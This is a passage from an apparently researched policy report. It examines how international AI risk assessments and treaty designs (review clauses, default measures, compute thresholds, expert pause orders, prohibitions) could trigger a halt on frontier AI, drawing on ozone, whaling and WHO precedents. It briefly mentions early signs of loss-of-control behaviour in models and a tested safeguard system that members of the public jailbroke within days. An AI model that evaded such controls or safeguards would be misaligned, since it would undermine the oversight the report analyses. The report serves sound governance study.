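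Ressa described the contents as "the minimum we all agree on". The report claims only a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point. If a treaty attached consequences to a finding, its drafters would have to decide whether a broad consensus was enough or whether a single dissenter could block the finding.

Even with full agreement, a halt protocol could not use these findings as they stand. They describe a gap between capabilities and safeguards but do not identify a point at which it becomes intolerable. The panel also does not compare what different limits would achieve. The ozone panels did so in 1989, when they projected chlorine under five options. The AI panel's mandate would allow such a comparison, just as the IPCC's mandate allows its emissions paths.

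Shortly before the report's launch, the US government restored access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, after withdrawing it without any role for an international assessment. At the launch, a journalist from Al Jazeera English asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to provide evidence. Ressa added that leaving them out makes the report usable in both Washington and Beijing.

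The panel does not always keep to this rule. In its report, it argues that agentic AI "demands action" and calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for continuous talks between governments and developers. Both statements are mild, but they come closer to advice than a plain account of the evidence would.

### What governments did with the report in Geneva

Governments received the findings at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Resolution 79/325 also created this forum, which meets for up to two days a year and brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaign groups. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers.

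The Dialogue set no limits and adopted no obligations. Under the resolution its product is a summary by its two co-chairs, which in 2026 were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds great promise but has wide-ranging implications, and countries need the capacity to use it as well as access.
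- Gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries benefit.
- Governments must protect human rights, and children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government or company can govern AI alone, and the UN is well placed to bring them together.

None of these points sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities or commits anyone to respond to the panel's warning about control. One reason may be that most governments wanted something else from the meeting. The organisers had gathered more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank help with building capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. Few countries have a frontier developer to restrain, and many worry more about being left without the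 technology.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise a private discussion among policy experts later that month. Several saw the Geneva talks as a good start, partly because the panel had brought safety into a UN debate that had focused on development. Others found the talks abstract and the next steps unclear. The United States took part only at working level, and its representative emphasised adoption and economic growth.

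The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027 and will inform that meeting. Participants in the experts' discussion understood the Dialogue to have a mandate for only one more session, but the resolution is more ambiguous. It convenes the Dialogue "annually" and names venues only for 2026 and 2027. It also allows the General Assembly to decide, in a review at the session that opens in September 2027, whether both bodies continue. The Montreal Protocol's panels do not face this risk of being discontinued, because the treaty requires them.

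### The International AI Safety Report

The older of the two global assessments began at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Britain commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. An interim version appeared in May 2024. The first full edition followed in January 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris, according to the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

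Thirty countries, the UN, the European Union and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated a member of the advisory panel for the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The nominees could comment on drafts, but the experts who wrote the report had "full discretion" over its content, so governments could not veto the findings. The report covers only general-purpose AI and concentrates on its risks, whereas the UN AI Panel also has to assess benefits. Neither the report nor the UN panel recommends policies.

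The 2025 edition divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. It reported broad agreement that the AI of the time could not escape human control, and wide disagreement about whether later systems might do so within several years. Two shorter updates followed that autumn because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report to cover. The October update dealt with capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update dealt with technical safeguards.

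The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, came out in February 2026, before a summit in New Delhi. It found early signs of behaviour that could contribute to a loss of control, though not yet at a dangerous level. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The drafters of a halt protocol would face the same choice between acting when a model cannot be shown to be safe and waiting for proof that it is dangerous.

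The governments at Bletchley asked for the report but did not promise to act on it. The summits that receive it produce declarations and voluntary pledges. Each host sets its own agenda, and the summits have moved away from safety. The British called theirs a safety summit, the French an action summit and the Indians an impact summit. An assessment can stay independent under these conditions, but there is no guarantee that governments will discuss its main findings.

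The two global assessments broadly agree about severe risks, but they are not fully independent, which makes their agreement weaker confirmation. Bengio leads both, and some other experts, such as the Indian computer scientist Balaraman Ravindran, have taken part in both. The UN AI Panel also cites the 2026 report for several central claims, including the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on thin evidence or wait until action may come too late. However, most of the panel's members did not write the earlier report, and the panel's members come from a wider range of countries.

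### Qualified alerts under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies in all 27 member states. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the models' capabilities could cause serious harm across the EU. These companies must test their models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these rules through its AI Office.

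Article 68 sets up a scientific panel to advise the AI Office. Its members must be experts independent of AI developers, a stricter rule than TEAP's. The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert under Article 90, which it may send if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or belongs in the systemic-risk class.

Suppose the panel suspects that a new model gives novices practical help in making a pathogen. The procedure would run as follows:

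1. The panel sends the AI Office a reasoned alert with the facts, its grounds for concern and a contact at the company. If it needs more information first, it can ask the Commission to demand documents from the company.
2. The Commission informs a board of member states' representatives and decides whether to look into the matter.
3. If it does, it may request documents and then evaluate the model itself or appoint experts to do so, including members of the panel. It can demand technical access, up to and including the source code.
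4. If the evaluation gives rise to "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may require the company to reduce the risk. It may also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is necessary and appropriate.
5. If the company refuses, the Commission may fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion.

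The panel's opinion can start a process that ends with a model leaving the European market. But the Commission makes every decision after the first step, and the Act uses "may" throughout. The Commission could read an alarming alert and do nothing, and it would not have to give the panel a vote or a public hearing.

The powers also concern models on the EU market. They do not extend to ordering a company to stop training a model, so a company could withdraw a product from Europe and keep developing a more capable one in California. An effective halt would need governments to act before models reach the market, and in the countries where companies train them.

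The procedure has little history. The Commission adopted detailed rules for the panel in March 2025 and invited applications that June. The Commission's powers to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models took effect only on 2 August 2026. European lawmakers can also postpone duties before they take effect. That summer, as Tanner and colleagues note, lawmakers deferred the Act's separate rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

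### Where these assessments fall on the scale

None of these assessments obliges a state to reconsider a rule. A review trigger needs an existing rule and a duty to review it, and the UN has neither for frontier AI. Resolution 79/325 requires the panel to present its report to the Dialogue. The report has about the same standing as an IPCC report that a climate conference "takes note" of, except that the Dialogue, unlike a climate conference, cannot adopt decisions.

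The resolution comes closest to a review duty in its instructions for 2027. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue "will hold" talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. They must take account of the summaries of earlier Dialogues and of contributions from other participants. The clause does not mention the scientific panel's reports, which would reach these talks only indirectly, and it does not require governments to agree on anything.

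The International AI Safety Report has an even weaker legal basis, since it depends on a summit request and governments' continued willingness to support it.

The EU's qualified alert does not match any rule on the scale. It is weaker than a review trigger because the Commission has no duty to respond, and it is not an evidence precondition because the Commission can investigate a model without one. Other parts of the AI Act do resemble the rules in the ozone treaty:

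| Rule | Nearest equivalent in the EU AI Act | Who makes the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Review trigger | The Commission must consider every year whether to change the list of banned AI practices | The Commission |
| Evidence precondition | The Commission may require a company to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious concern | The Commission, with outside experts if it wishes |
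| Automatic trigger | The Act presumes that a model has the capabilities of the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations | The developer, which must notify the Commission within two weeks |

The computing threshold applies without a vote, so a company cannot delay its duties by lobbying for a favourable one, though it can still argue that its model is an exception. The threshold works this way because a developer can count calculations fairly easily, whereas "serious and substantiated concern" calls for judgement. Because training compute is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is, the Act also lets the panel send an alert about a model below the threshold, and the Commission may then place that model in the systemic-risk class.

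All three rules could serve as models for parts of a halt protocol, but each relies on a regulator that already has authority over the companies. The EU was able to create one because its members had long accepted common laws and a common court. The United States and China, whose companies develop almost all of the leading general-purpose models, have no comparable shared institution.

### Guterres's call for a framework within a year

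UN Secretary-General António Guterres has been pressing governments to create rules that the panel's findings could inform. When the panel released its report in July, he told them "Do not wait" (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). IISD reports that in Geneva a few days later, he named "red lines" as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency.

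On 23 November 2026, at the close of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres went further and urged countries to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for managing AI risks with "independent, credible oversight". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted independent ways to evaluate powerful models and more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Governments could start with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026).

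He repeated the call at the UN Security Council the next day, asking for "common baselines" for the most advanced models, shared ways of testing for dangers and checking the results, and protections to match (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

Common baselines would give the UN system what it most obviously lacks, a rule for an assessment to revise. If governments agreed, for example, that developers must be able to prevent a model from helping novices make biological weapons, the panel could report each year on whether any developer can do so. Common test methods would make results from different companies and countries comparable. At present the main arrangements are national and partly voluntary. Under a US executive order of June 2026, developers may give the federal government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release, but Tanner and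 colleagues point out that the order rules out compulsory licensing.

The proposal is vague on points that a halt protocol would have to specify. Press accounts of the two speeches do not mention a binding treaty for civilian AI, a threshold for stopping development or a voting rule. Guterres did explicitly ask for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons. His framework could turn out to be a review mechanism like the Montreal Protocol's, or a voluntary code with an annual report.

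The summit's results were modest. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said participants had urged support for an initiative to keep frontier models under human control. In the Bridgetown Call to Action, the participants asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. As in Geneva, the specific requests concerned access to the technology more than limits on it.

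A year would be a short but not impossible time in which to negotiate a treaty. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol in about nine months, but they already had a framework convention, and industry had begun to look for substitutes. AI companies are divided over whether to slow down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. It describes President Trump's September agreement with company leaders as mainly self-regulation.

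Governments may also disagree about where to negotiate. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would have its headquarters in Shanghai. If the organization produced its own assessments, a treaty would have to specify which body's findings counted. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) notes that Guterres's term ends in December, so his successor would be in office for 11 of the 12 months he proposed.

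## Treaty designs in which an assessment would trigger an AI halt

A halt protocol could tie the start of a halt to an assessment in at least five ways. They differ most in what happens if governments disagree after an alarming finding.

| Design | The clause in plain words | Who has to act | If governments deadlock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | After an adverse finding the parties must meet, and they may vote to start the halt | Supporters of the halt | No halt |
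| Default measure | The halt starts a set time after an adverse finding unless a set majority votes to stop it | Opponents of the halt | The halt starts |
| Automatic trigger | The halt starts when a measurement passes a set threshold | The body that measures | The halt starts |
| Expert order | An agency or official may order a pause | The agency or official | It depends on whether governments can overrule the order |
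| Prohibition until a finding of safety | The parties ban development from the start and allow it only after a finding that it is safe | Those who want to resume | The ban continues |

### A review clause with a vote to activate the halt

On the Montreal model, the parties would have to meet after each assessment and could vote to start the halt based on its findings. The terms of the halt would already be in the treaty, so the vote would bind every party without a new ratification. The ozone adjustments show that this procedure can work, but they mostly dealt with chemicals that industry could replace. The 1982 moratorium on commercial whaling is a closer precedent for stopping a whole industry.

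The 1946 whaling convention lets its members, meeting as the International Whaling Commission, change catch limits by a three-quarters majority, but the changes "shall be based on scientific findings". In July 1982 the commission voted 25 to 7, with five abstentions, to set commercial catch limits for every whale stock at zero from the 1985–86 season. Its scientific committee had not recommended a general ban, and some stocks were in much better condition than others. Supporters argued that the estimates were too uncertain to set safe limits, while opponents replied that uncertainty did not count as a scientific finding. The convention did not give anyone the power to settle the dispute, so the majority's reading prevailed.

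A UN conference called for a ten-year moratorium on commercial whaling in 1972, and the International Whaling Commission refused. Over the following decade, the commission's membership changed more than the science did, as many countries that did not hunt whales joined and voted for the ban. Similarly, most countries have no frontier AI developer, and under a simple majority rule they could impose a halt on the few that do. Expecting this, those few would probably refuse to join unless the voting rule protected them.

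The whaling convention protected outvoted members by letting them opt out. Japan, Norway, Peru and the Soviet Union objected to the moratorium in time and were not bound by it. Japan later withdrew its objection under American pressure, including a threat to its access to US fishing grounds, but Norway still hunts whales under its objection. An AI halt would fail if it allowed the same opt-out, because the states most likely to opt out are the ones training the models.

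The AI proposal closest to a review clause comes from the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute. Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, propose a framework convention with an early protocol on public safety. The protocol would sort AI systems into four tiers:

- Systems with negligible global risk would need no common rules.
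- Systems with manageable risk would need a licence that meets common standards.
- Only a joint international laboratory could develop and run systems with a higher but tolerable risk.
- Nobody could develop systems with unacceptable risk until adequate safeguards existed.

A scientific Commission would assess how risky each type of system is and advise a political Council, which would set the boundaries between the tiers and decide on enforcement. If the scientists disagreed, regulators would rely on the most cautious of the reasonable estimates. A warning from a minority of experts could therefore count for more than it would at the IPCC, where delegates look for wording that everyone accepts. The proposal does not specify how the Council would vote, or whether a Commission assessment could move a system into the banned tier without the Council's approval. If it could do so, the design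 would be closer to an automatic trigger.

In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) expect governments to agree on strong rules only after a crisis. They want states to draft "off-the-shelf" treaties in advance, with agreed language, modules to suit different emergencies, and "red lines" that describe unacceptable risks. Crossing a red line would allow certain protocols to start, such as reporting of threats from AI-designed biological weapons, but would not bring a treaty into force. They accept that the use of any draft would depend on political will at the time.

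The same paper recommends emergency powers in national law that start automatically under pre-defined "trigger" conditions. A government could use these powers to demand data quickly or impose temporary limits on operations. The treaty templates have no such trigger.

Wilkinson and colleagues cite the Kigali Amendment on HFCs as a precedent for drafting early, describing it as ready years before governments could agree on it. The example is weaker than their description suggests, because governments spent seven years arguing over proposals for the amendment and delegates were still working on the text on the last night of negotiations. An early draft can save time on wording, but governments would still have to agree on who accepts which limits.

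### A default measure that a majority can stop

Under a default clause, a finding would start the halt without its supporters having to win a vote. The 50% cut in CFCs that the Montreal Protocol scheduled in 1987 worked in much the same way, except that it didn't need a finding to start. The parties replaced that cut before anyone tried to stop it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has tested a system in which expert rulings take effect by default. Before 1995, a government that lost a trade dispute could block the panel's report by withholding its consent. Under the WTO's rules, the report takes effect unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject it, and members have never done so. The United States weakened this system by blocking appointments to the WTO's appeals body until it had too few members to hear cases. Since December 2019, a losing government has been able to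 keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to that body, which cannot hear the appeal.

The European Union adopted a similar rule in 2011 for euro countries that run excessive budget deficits. If the European Commission recommends a fine, the fine takes effect unless a weighted majority of governments rejects it within ten days. In July 2016 the Commission could have recommended fining Spain and Portugal up to 0.2% of their national income, but it recommended fines of zero.

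In both cases the pressure moved from the vote to the body that made the finding. A government that could not win a vote against an AI halt would have the same reason to leave seats on the assessment panel empty or persuade panel members to soften their wording. A default clause would therefore need rules that keep the panel running, such as letting members stay in office until someone replaces them.

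None of the main AI proposals starts a halt this way, and several set the default in the other direction. One of these is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Superintelligence means AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task. In the MIRI draft, an emergency tightening of the limits lapses after 30 days unless governments approve it. In another version of the text, a developer that reports a medium-sized training run may go ahead if the inspectors do not respond within 30 days, though the inspectors can extend that period.

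*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes limits that would end after five years unless the parties agreed on what should follow. This default makes a treaty easier to sign, because a government knows that its consent will be needed again, but it also means that a deadlock would let development continue.

### An automatic trigger at a measured threshold

Fisheries managers have long used fixed formulas to turn an estimate of a fish stock into a catch limit.

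In Alaska, scientists estimate the weight of spawning fish as a share of what it would be without fishing. If a cod stock is above 40% of that level, boats may fish at the full permitted rate. Below 40% the rate falls in a straight line. With *B* as the estimated share, the formula is:

permitted rate = full rate × (*B*/40% − 0.05) / 0.95

At 30%, boats may fish at about 74% of the full rate, and at just over 20%, about 47%. Below 20%, targeted fishing for cod stops, partly to leave food for endangered sea lions. In late 2019, after a marine heatwave, scientists estimated that the Gulf of Alaska stock had fallen below 20%. Managers closed the federal cod fishery for 2020 and reopened it with a small catch limit in 2021.

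The rule stopped an industry for a year based on an estimate. Managers still had to set the catch limit formally, but US law bars them from exceeding the level their scientific advisers recommend. European Union ministers, who negotiate catch limits every year, set most limits in the north-east Atlantic above the scientific advice for many years.

International examples are less severe. In 2011 the countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna adopted a formula that uses survey and catch data to set a total quota every three years. The spawning stock has since grown from about 5% of its unfished level to more than 20%, and the quota has more than doubled. The countries had negotiated a 20% cut in the quota in 2009, before they had the formula. Because the formula has mostly allowed them to catch more, its record is weak evidence of whether governments would obey a formula that required them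 to stop.

Unlike a halt on frontier AI, the Alaskan rule also takes effect gradually. The permitted rate falls steadily between 40% and 20%, so boat owners can see a closure coming and a small error in the estimate usually costs them little. A clause with a single threshold would switch from allowing everything to allowing nothing, which gives companies a strong reason to contest any result close to the threshold.

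The nearest AI proposal uses training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent any training run above a set limit. Licences, export controls and a register of chips would enforce the limit, and future chips might block larger runs. Al Ramiah and colleagues chose compute because authorities can count it before a model exists. They argue that tests for dangerous abilities cannot serve as the main trigger because they miss dangers that nobody thought to test for.

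An expert panel would revise the limit regularly, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, to hold ability steady over three years, the panel would have to lower a limit of 10²⁵ calculations per run by a factor of 27, to about 3.7 × 10²³.

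Al Ramiah and colleagues would use tests of what models can do for this task. When a model matched an earlier one's results using less computing power, the panel would lower the limit accordingly. They do not say which tests to use.

An assessment would therefore change the limit but would not start the pause. If a model just below the limit turned out to be dangerous, this rule alone would not stop it until the panel had acted. The initial limit is also in dispute. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports suggested thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a ten-thousandfold range. Most of these thresholds would trigger oversight rather than a ban.

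### One adverse finding under three designs

Suppose a halt protocol has 90 parties, six of which are home to frontier AI developers. On 1 March 2030 its panel reports that a new model helps untrained people with most of the steps in making a dangerous pathogen, and that the developer's safeguards do not reliably prevent this. Any proposal put to a vote needs the support of two-thirds of the parties, including at least four of the six frontier states. Assume all 90 parties vote.

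Under a review clause, supporters of the halt need 60 votes. Any 31 parties can block it, and so can three frontier states on their own. If the treaty used the Montreal Protocol's notice periods, a proposal sent out on the day of the report could not reach a vote before September, and the halt would begin no earlier than March 2031. An emergency meeting within two weeks would bring that date forward by almost a year, but supporters would still need 60 votes.

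Under a default measure with a 30-day window, the halt begins on 31 March 2030 unless 60 parties, including four frontier states, vote to stop it. Three frontier states that want the halt can block that vote, even if every other party opposes the halt.

Now suppose that 52 parties want the halt, including two frontier states, and 38 do not, including the other four. The review clause would not produce a halt, because adopting one takes 60 votes, but the default measure would, because blocking one also takes 60.

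The halt would then begin against the wishes of four of the six states that must carry it out. Those four would break the treaty if they ignored the halt, but they could instead announce their withdrawal. A default clause can overcome a deadlock among governments that want to stay in the treaty. If the frontier states would rather leave, the conditions for withdrawal matter more than the voting rule.

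An automatic trigger would need a test specified in the protocol as well as the panel's report, because "most of the steps" is a judgement rather than a measurement. For example, the halt could start if more than half of 100 untrained people completed a harmless task of similar difficulty with the model's help. If 56 succeeded, the testing body would certify the result and the halt would begin that day. The developer could object that the result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so the true rate might be below half. The clause would need to state in advance whether the observed figure is enough to trigger the halt.

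| | Review clause | Default measure | Automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the experts must produce | A report | A report that meets the treaty's definition of an adverse finding | A certified result above the threshold |
| What governments must do to start the halt | Cast 60 votes, including those of four frontier states | Nothing | Nothing |
| Who can block it | Any 31 parties, or any three frontier states | 60 parties, including four frontier states | Nobody by voting; a developer or its government by withholding the model from the test |
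| Earliest start | March 2031 with the Montreal Protocol's notice periods | 31 March 2030 | The day of certification |

The drafters could treat a refusal to test a model as a result above the threshold. Under any of the three designs, each frontier state would also need a national law that lets it order companies to stop.

### An expert agency or official with the power to order a pause

A protocol could avoid votes at the critical moment by giving an agency, or the person in charge of it, the power to order a pause. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a limited form of this power. Under the International Health Regulations, its Director-General decides whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from an emergency committee of outside experts. In January 2020 the procedure took eight days longer than it might have:

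| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2019 | WHO learns of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan, China |
| 20 January 2020 | Chinese officials confirm that the new virus spreads between people |
| 22 to 23 January | The emergency committee meets and splits; the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, does not declare an emergency |
| 30 January | The committee meets again and advises a declaration; Tedros makes it the same day |

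Between the two meetings, confirmed cases rose from about 580 to more than 7,800, partly because China was testing more people. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that WHO could have declared the emergency at the first meeting. It also found that many countries did little in February, after the declaration. WHO's recommendations are not binding, and many governments closed their borders to travellers from China against its advice. Wilkinson and colleagues treat the pandemic as a warning for AI, partly because WHO had no means of enforcement.

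WHO Director-General Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus could declare an emergency without his advisory committee's agreement, and he did so over mpox, a viral disease, in July 2022, when its members leaned nine to six against. This authority allows an official to act when experts are divided, but does not guarantee that he will. In January 2020, the committee on the new coronavirus could only advise for or against declaring an emergency, and it asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. Similarly, the head of an AI agency would probably hesitate if their only power was to stop the whole industry. The power to pause one model or one training run would be easier to use.

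Scholefield and colleagues propose something close to this, which they call a conditional AI safety treaty. It would rely on AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have created to test advanced models. The procedure would have four steps:

1. The institutes set a threshold of training compute, to which they may add other measures.
2. Developers of models above it must submit to tests during training, at intervals that the institutes approve.
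3. The institutes decide whether a model poses an unacceptable risk through misuse, malfunction or loss of control.
4. If they find that it does, the states in the treaty must ensure that its development stops.

Unlike WHO's recommendations, the finding would create a duty, and governments would not vote on it. It would stop only one model, not the whole industry. The outline does not specify whether one institute could make the finding or several would have to agree. This matters because the institutes belong to governments. Scholefield and colleagues note that an institute may be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from its own country, so the others would have to accept its results. American and Chinese institutes would then each be judging their own country's companies.

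The MIRI draft has an international agency instead, the Coalition Technical Body, whose Director-General answers to an Executive Council. The council would at first consist of the United States and China. The draft bans large training runs from the day it takes effect, and the agency supervises what remains:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned |
| More than 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Banned |
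| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed only with written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Less than 10²² | No approval needed |

The agency can exempt projects it considers safe, such as self-driving cars. If its monitoring of a permitted run shows "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order that run, or every run of the same kind, to pause until it considers them safe to continue.

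The Director-General can also change the limits on training, on the size of unmonitored chip clusters and on permitted research. Any member of the council can veto an ordinary change. In an emergency the Director-General can make a change at once, but it lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, and either the United States or China can block that approval. The council can also dismiss the Director-General.

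The pause orders go further than anything WHO can issue, but they depend on the same two governments, the United States and China. Each council member can veto the agency's decisions, apparently including pause orders. MIRI's researchers accept this because they think no agreement could work without both countries. An order against an American or Chinese project would therefore last only as long as that country accepted it, although a veto would at least show the other country that it had refused.

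In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, Scher (2025) cited the Montreal Protocol as a useful precedent but contrasted the CFC market, which he put at about $10 billion, with the $4 trillion market value of the chip maker Nvidia. Comparing the size of a market with the price of a company exaggerates the gap, but the AI industry clearly has far more to lose. Scher thinks one difference from nuclear weapons favours a treaty, because a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that nobody can control would threaten its owner too. That argument will persuade only governments that already believe control is likely to fail.

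### A prohibition that a finding of safety would lift

The last design reverses the burden of proof: the parties ban a kind of development at the outset and use assessments only to decide whether to lift the ban. In October 2025, researchers and public figures launched a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and tens of thousands of people signed it. As Scher and colleagues quote it, the prohibition should last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", along with strong public support. The statement is an appeal, not a treaty text, and it does not name a body to decide when scientists have reached a consensus.

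MIRI's researchers defend an early ban by arguing that nobody can predict how much training will produce a dangerous model. A treaty triggered by an alarming finding could take effect only after someone had built the model that caused the alarm. Governments would then have to control the use of that model as well as the training of new ones, which would require much more intrusive inspections.

This is a serious objection to any rule that waits for danger to appear, but an early ban would make it hard to show that a system is safe. A drug company can run trials of a new medicine and show the results to a regulator. Under a ban, nobody may build the systems in question, so evidence of their safety would have to come from theory and from weaker models. That evidence might never satisfy a cautious scientist, and the world would meanwhile give up whatever good the technology could do.

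The whaling moratorium shows what can happen when a ban depends on a later assessment. The 1982 decision required the International Whaling Commission to review the ban "based upon the best scientific advice" and consider other catch limits by 1990. Its scientific committee developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales hunters could take from each stock. When the commission declined to adopt the method in 1993, the committee's chairman resigned in protest. The commission accepted the method in principle the next year but wanted an inspection system in place before using it, and members never agreed on one.

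Lifting the whaling ban takes a three-quarters majority, and many members had come to oppose whaling on principle, regardless of the state of whale stocks. Iceland left in 1992, though it later returned. Japan left in 2019, after the commission rejected its proposal to resume limited hunting by 41 votes to 27. A finding of safety might likewise not end an AI ban if enough governments had come to value the ban for its effect on jobs or the balance of power.

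According to Finke, this gap is common. He reviewed the terms of arms control and environmental agreements, including the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, the Paris Agreement and the ozone treaties, and found none that specified the conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and its limits would end. They mainly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. He compares several conditions for relaxing a limit on training compute:

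- **A fixed time limit** is easy to verify, but its expiry does not show that development has become safe.
- **A period without serious AI incidents** is weak evidence, because it shows only that models were safe under the restrictions. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose.
- **A single international AI project** would end the race between companies, but creating it would take more cooperation than governments may be capable of.
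- **Approval by a council of experts** addresses the risk most directly, but the parties would have to agree on what to ask the council.

The council could estimate the probability of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, but governments might reject the estimate because they weigh the risks differently. Alternatively, the parties could give the council a list of technical problems and relax the limit once researchers had solved them. One item might be a capable model that paid testers cannot trick into producing harmful output. Finke describes a system that was tested this way for 3,000 hours without any tester getting harmful answers in all ten test cases. When the developer opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days, so a council that had approved the system after the first round would have been wrong.

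Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, and the parties would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree on conditions, they could agree to extend the treaty for two years or let it end. A state could withdraw at four months' notice if extraordinary events required it. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, and he wants members to be able to respond if a country outside the treaty starts to catch up.

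The MIRI draft is stricter. It has no end date, and only the council can amend it, by consensus. The accompanying paper suggests conditions that should be met first: a safety field with a record of success over many years, expert agreement that its methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious project under global supervision. The treaty text does not include these conditions, so the United States and China would decide for themselves when they had been met. A country leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters of AI chips.

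The two proposals would give opposite results in a dispute over whether AI had become safe. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could keep the ban in place by refusing to change it. Under Finke's, a state that wanted to resume could reject both the conditions and the extension, and the limit would apparently lapse. The choice between them depends on whether it seems worse to end a halt too early or to be unable to end it. A government that fears the second may not sign a treaty without a way to end the halt, even if it accepts that the danger is real.

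### Which proposals give scientists a formal role

| Proposal | Expert body | What it could do | Who could overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Set the compute threshold, test models and make findings that oblige states to pause them | Nobody, in the outline |
| MIRI draft | Staff of the Coalition Technical Body | Order pauses and tighten limits for 30 days | The United States or China |
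| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | A scientific Commission | Assess risks and advise | The Council |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | An expert panel | Revise the compute limit | Not specified |
| Finke | A new organisation | Propose conditions for relaxing the limit | The parties |
| Wilkinson and colleagues | AI safety institutes | Advise and assist in a crisis | Governments |

Only the Commission in CIGI's proposal closely resembles the Montreal Protocol's scientific panel, and like that panel it would leave the decision to governments. The proposals give the strongest powers to bodies that can test models or inspect training runs themselves. None of them would let the UN AI Panel or the International AI Safety Report trigger a halt. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest the UN panel as one body that could host reviews of how well efforts to prevent a crisis had worked.

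Because both of those global assessments depend on what companies disclose, a government facing a halt could easily dispute their findings. The assessments could still serve as the first stage of a trigger. A warning from the UN panel might oblige an inspection agency to test a particular model within a fixed number of days, and the result could then start a pause. The UN panel would not need access to company secrets under this design.

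## Whether AI risk assessments could support such a trigger

Under a halt trigger, governments would rely on AI assessments far more than they have so far. The ozone panels could measure chlorine in the air, and the parties had decades to correct mistakes. AI assessors have no comparable measurement and much less time, and most of the evidence belongs to the companies whose work a halt would stop. Careful drafting could solve some of these problems, but probably not all.

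### Does AI have anything like chlorine loading?

Chlorine loading worked well as a measure because it combined many chemicals in one figure that laboratories in any country could check. Scientists could also estimate how each proposed limit would change it. But it was only a proxy for harm, and nobody foresaw the level at which Antarctic ozone would collapse. A measure for AI could also be imperfect, but it would have to rise with the danger and be hard to dispute.

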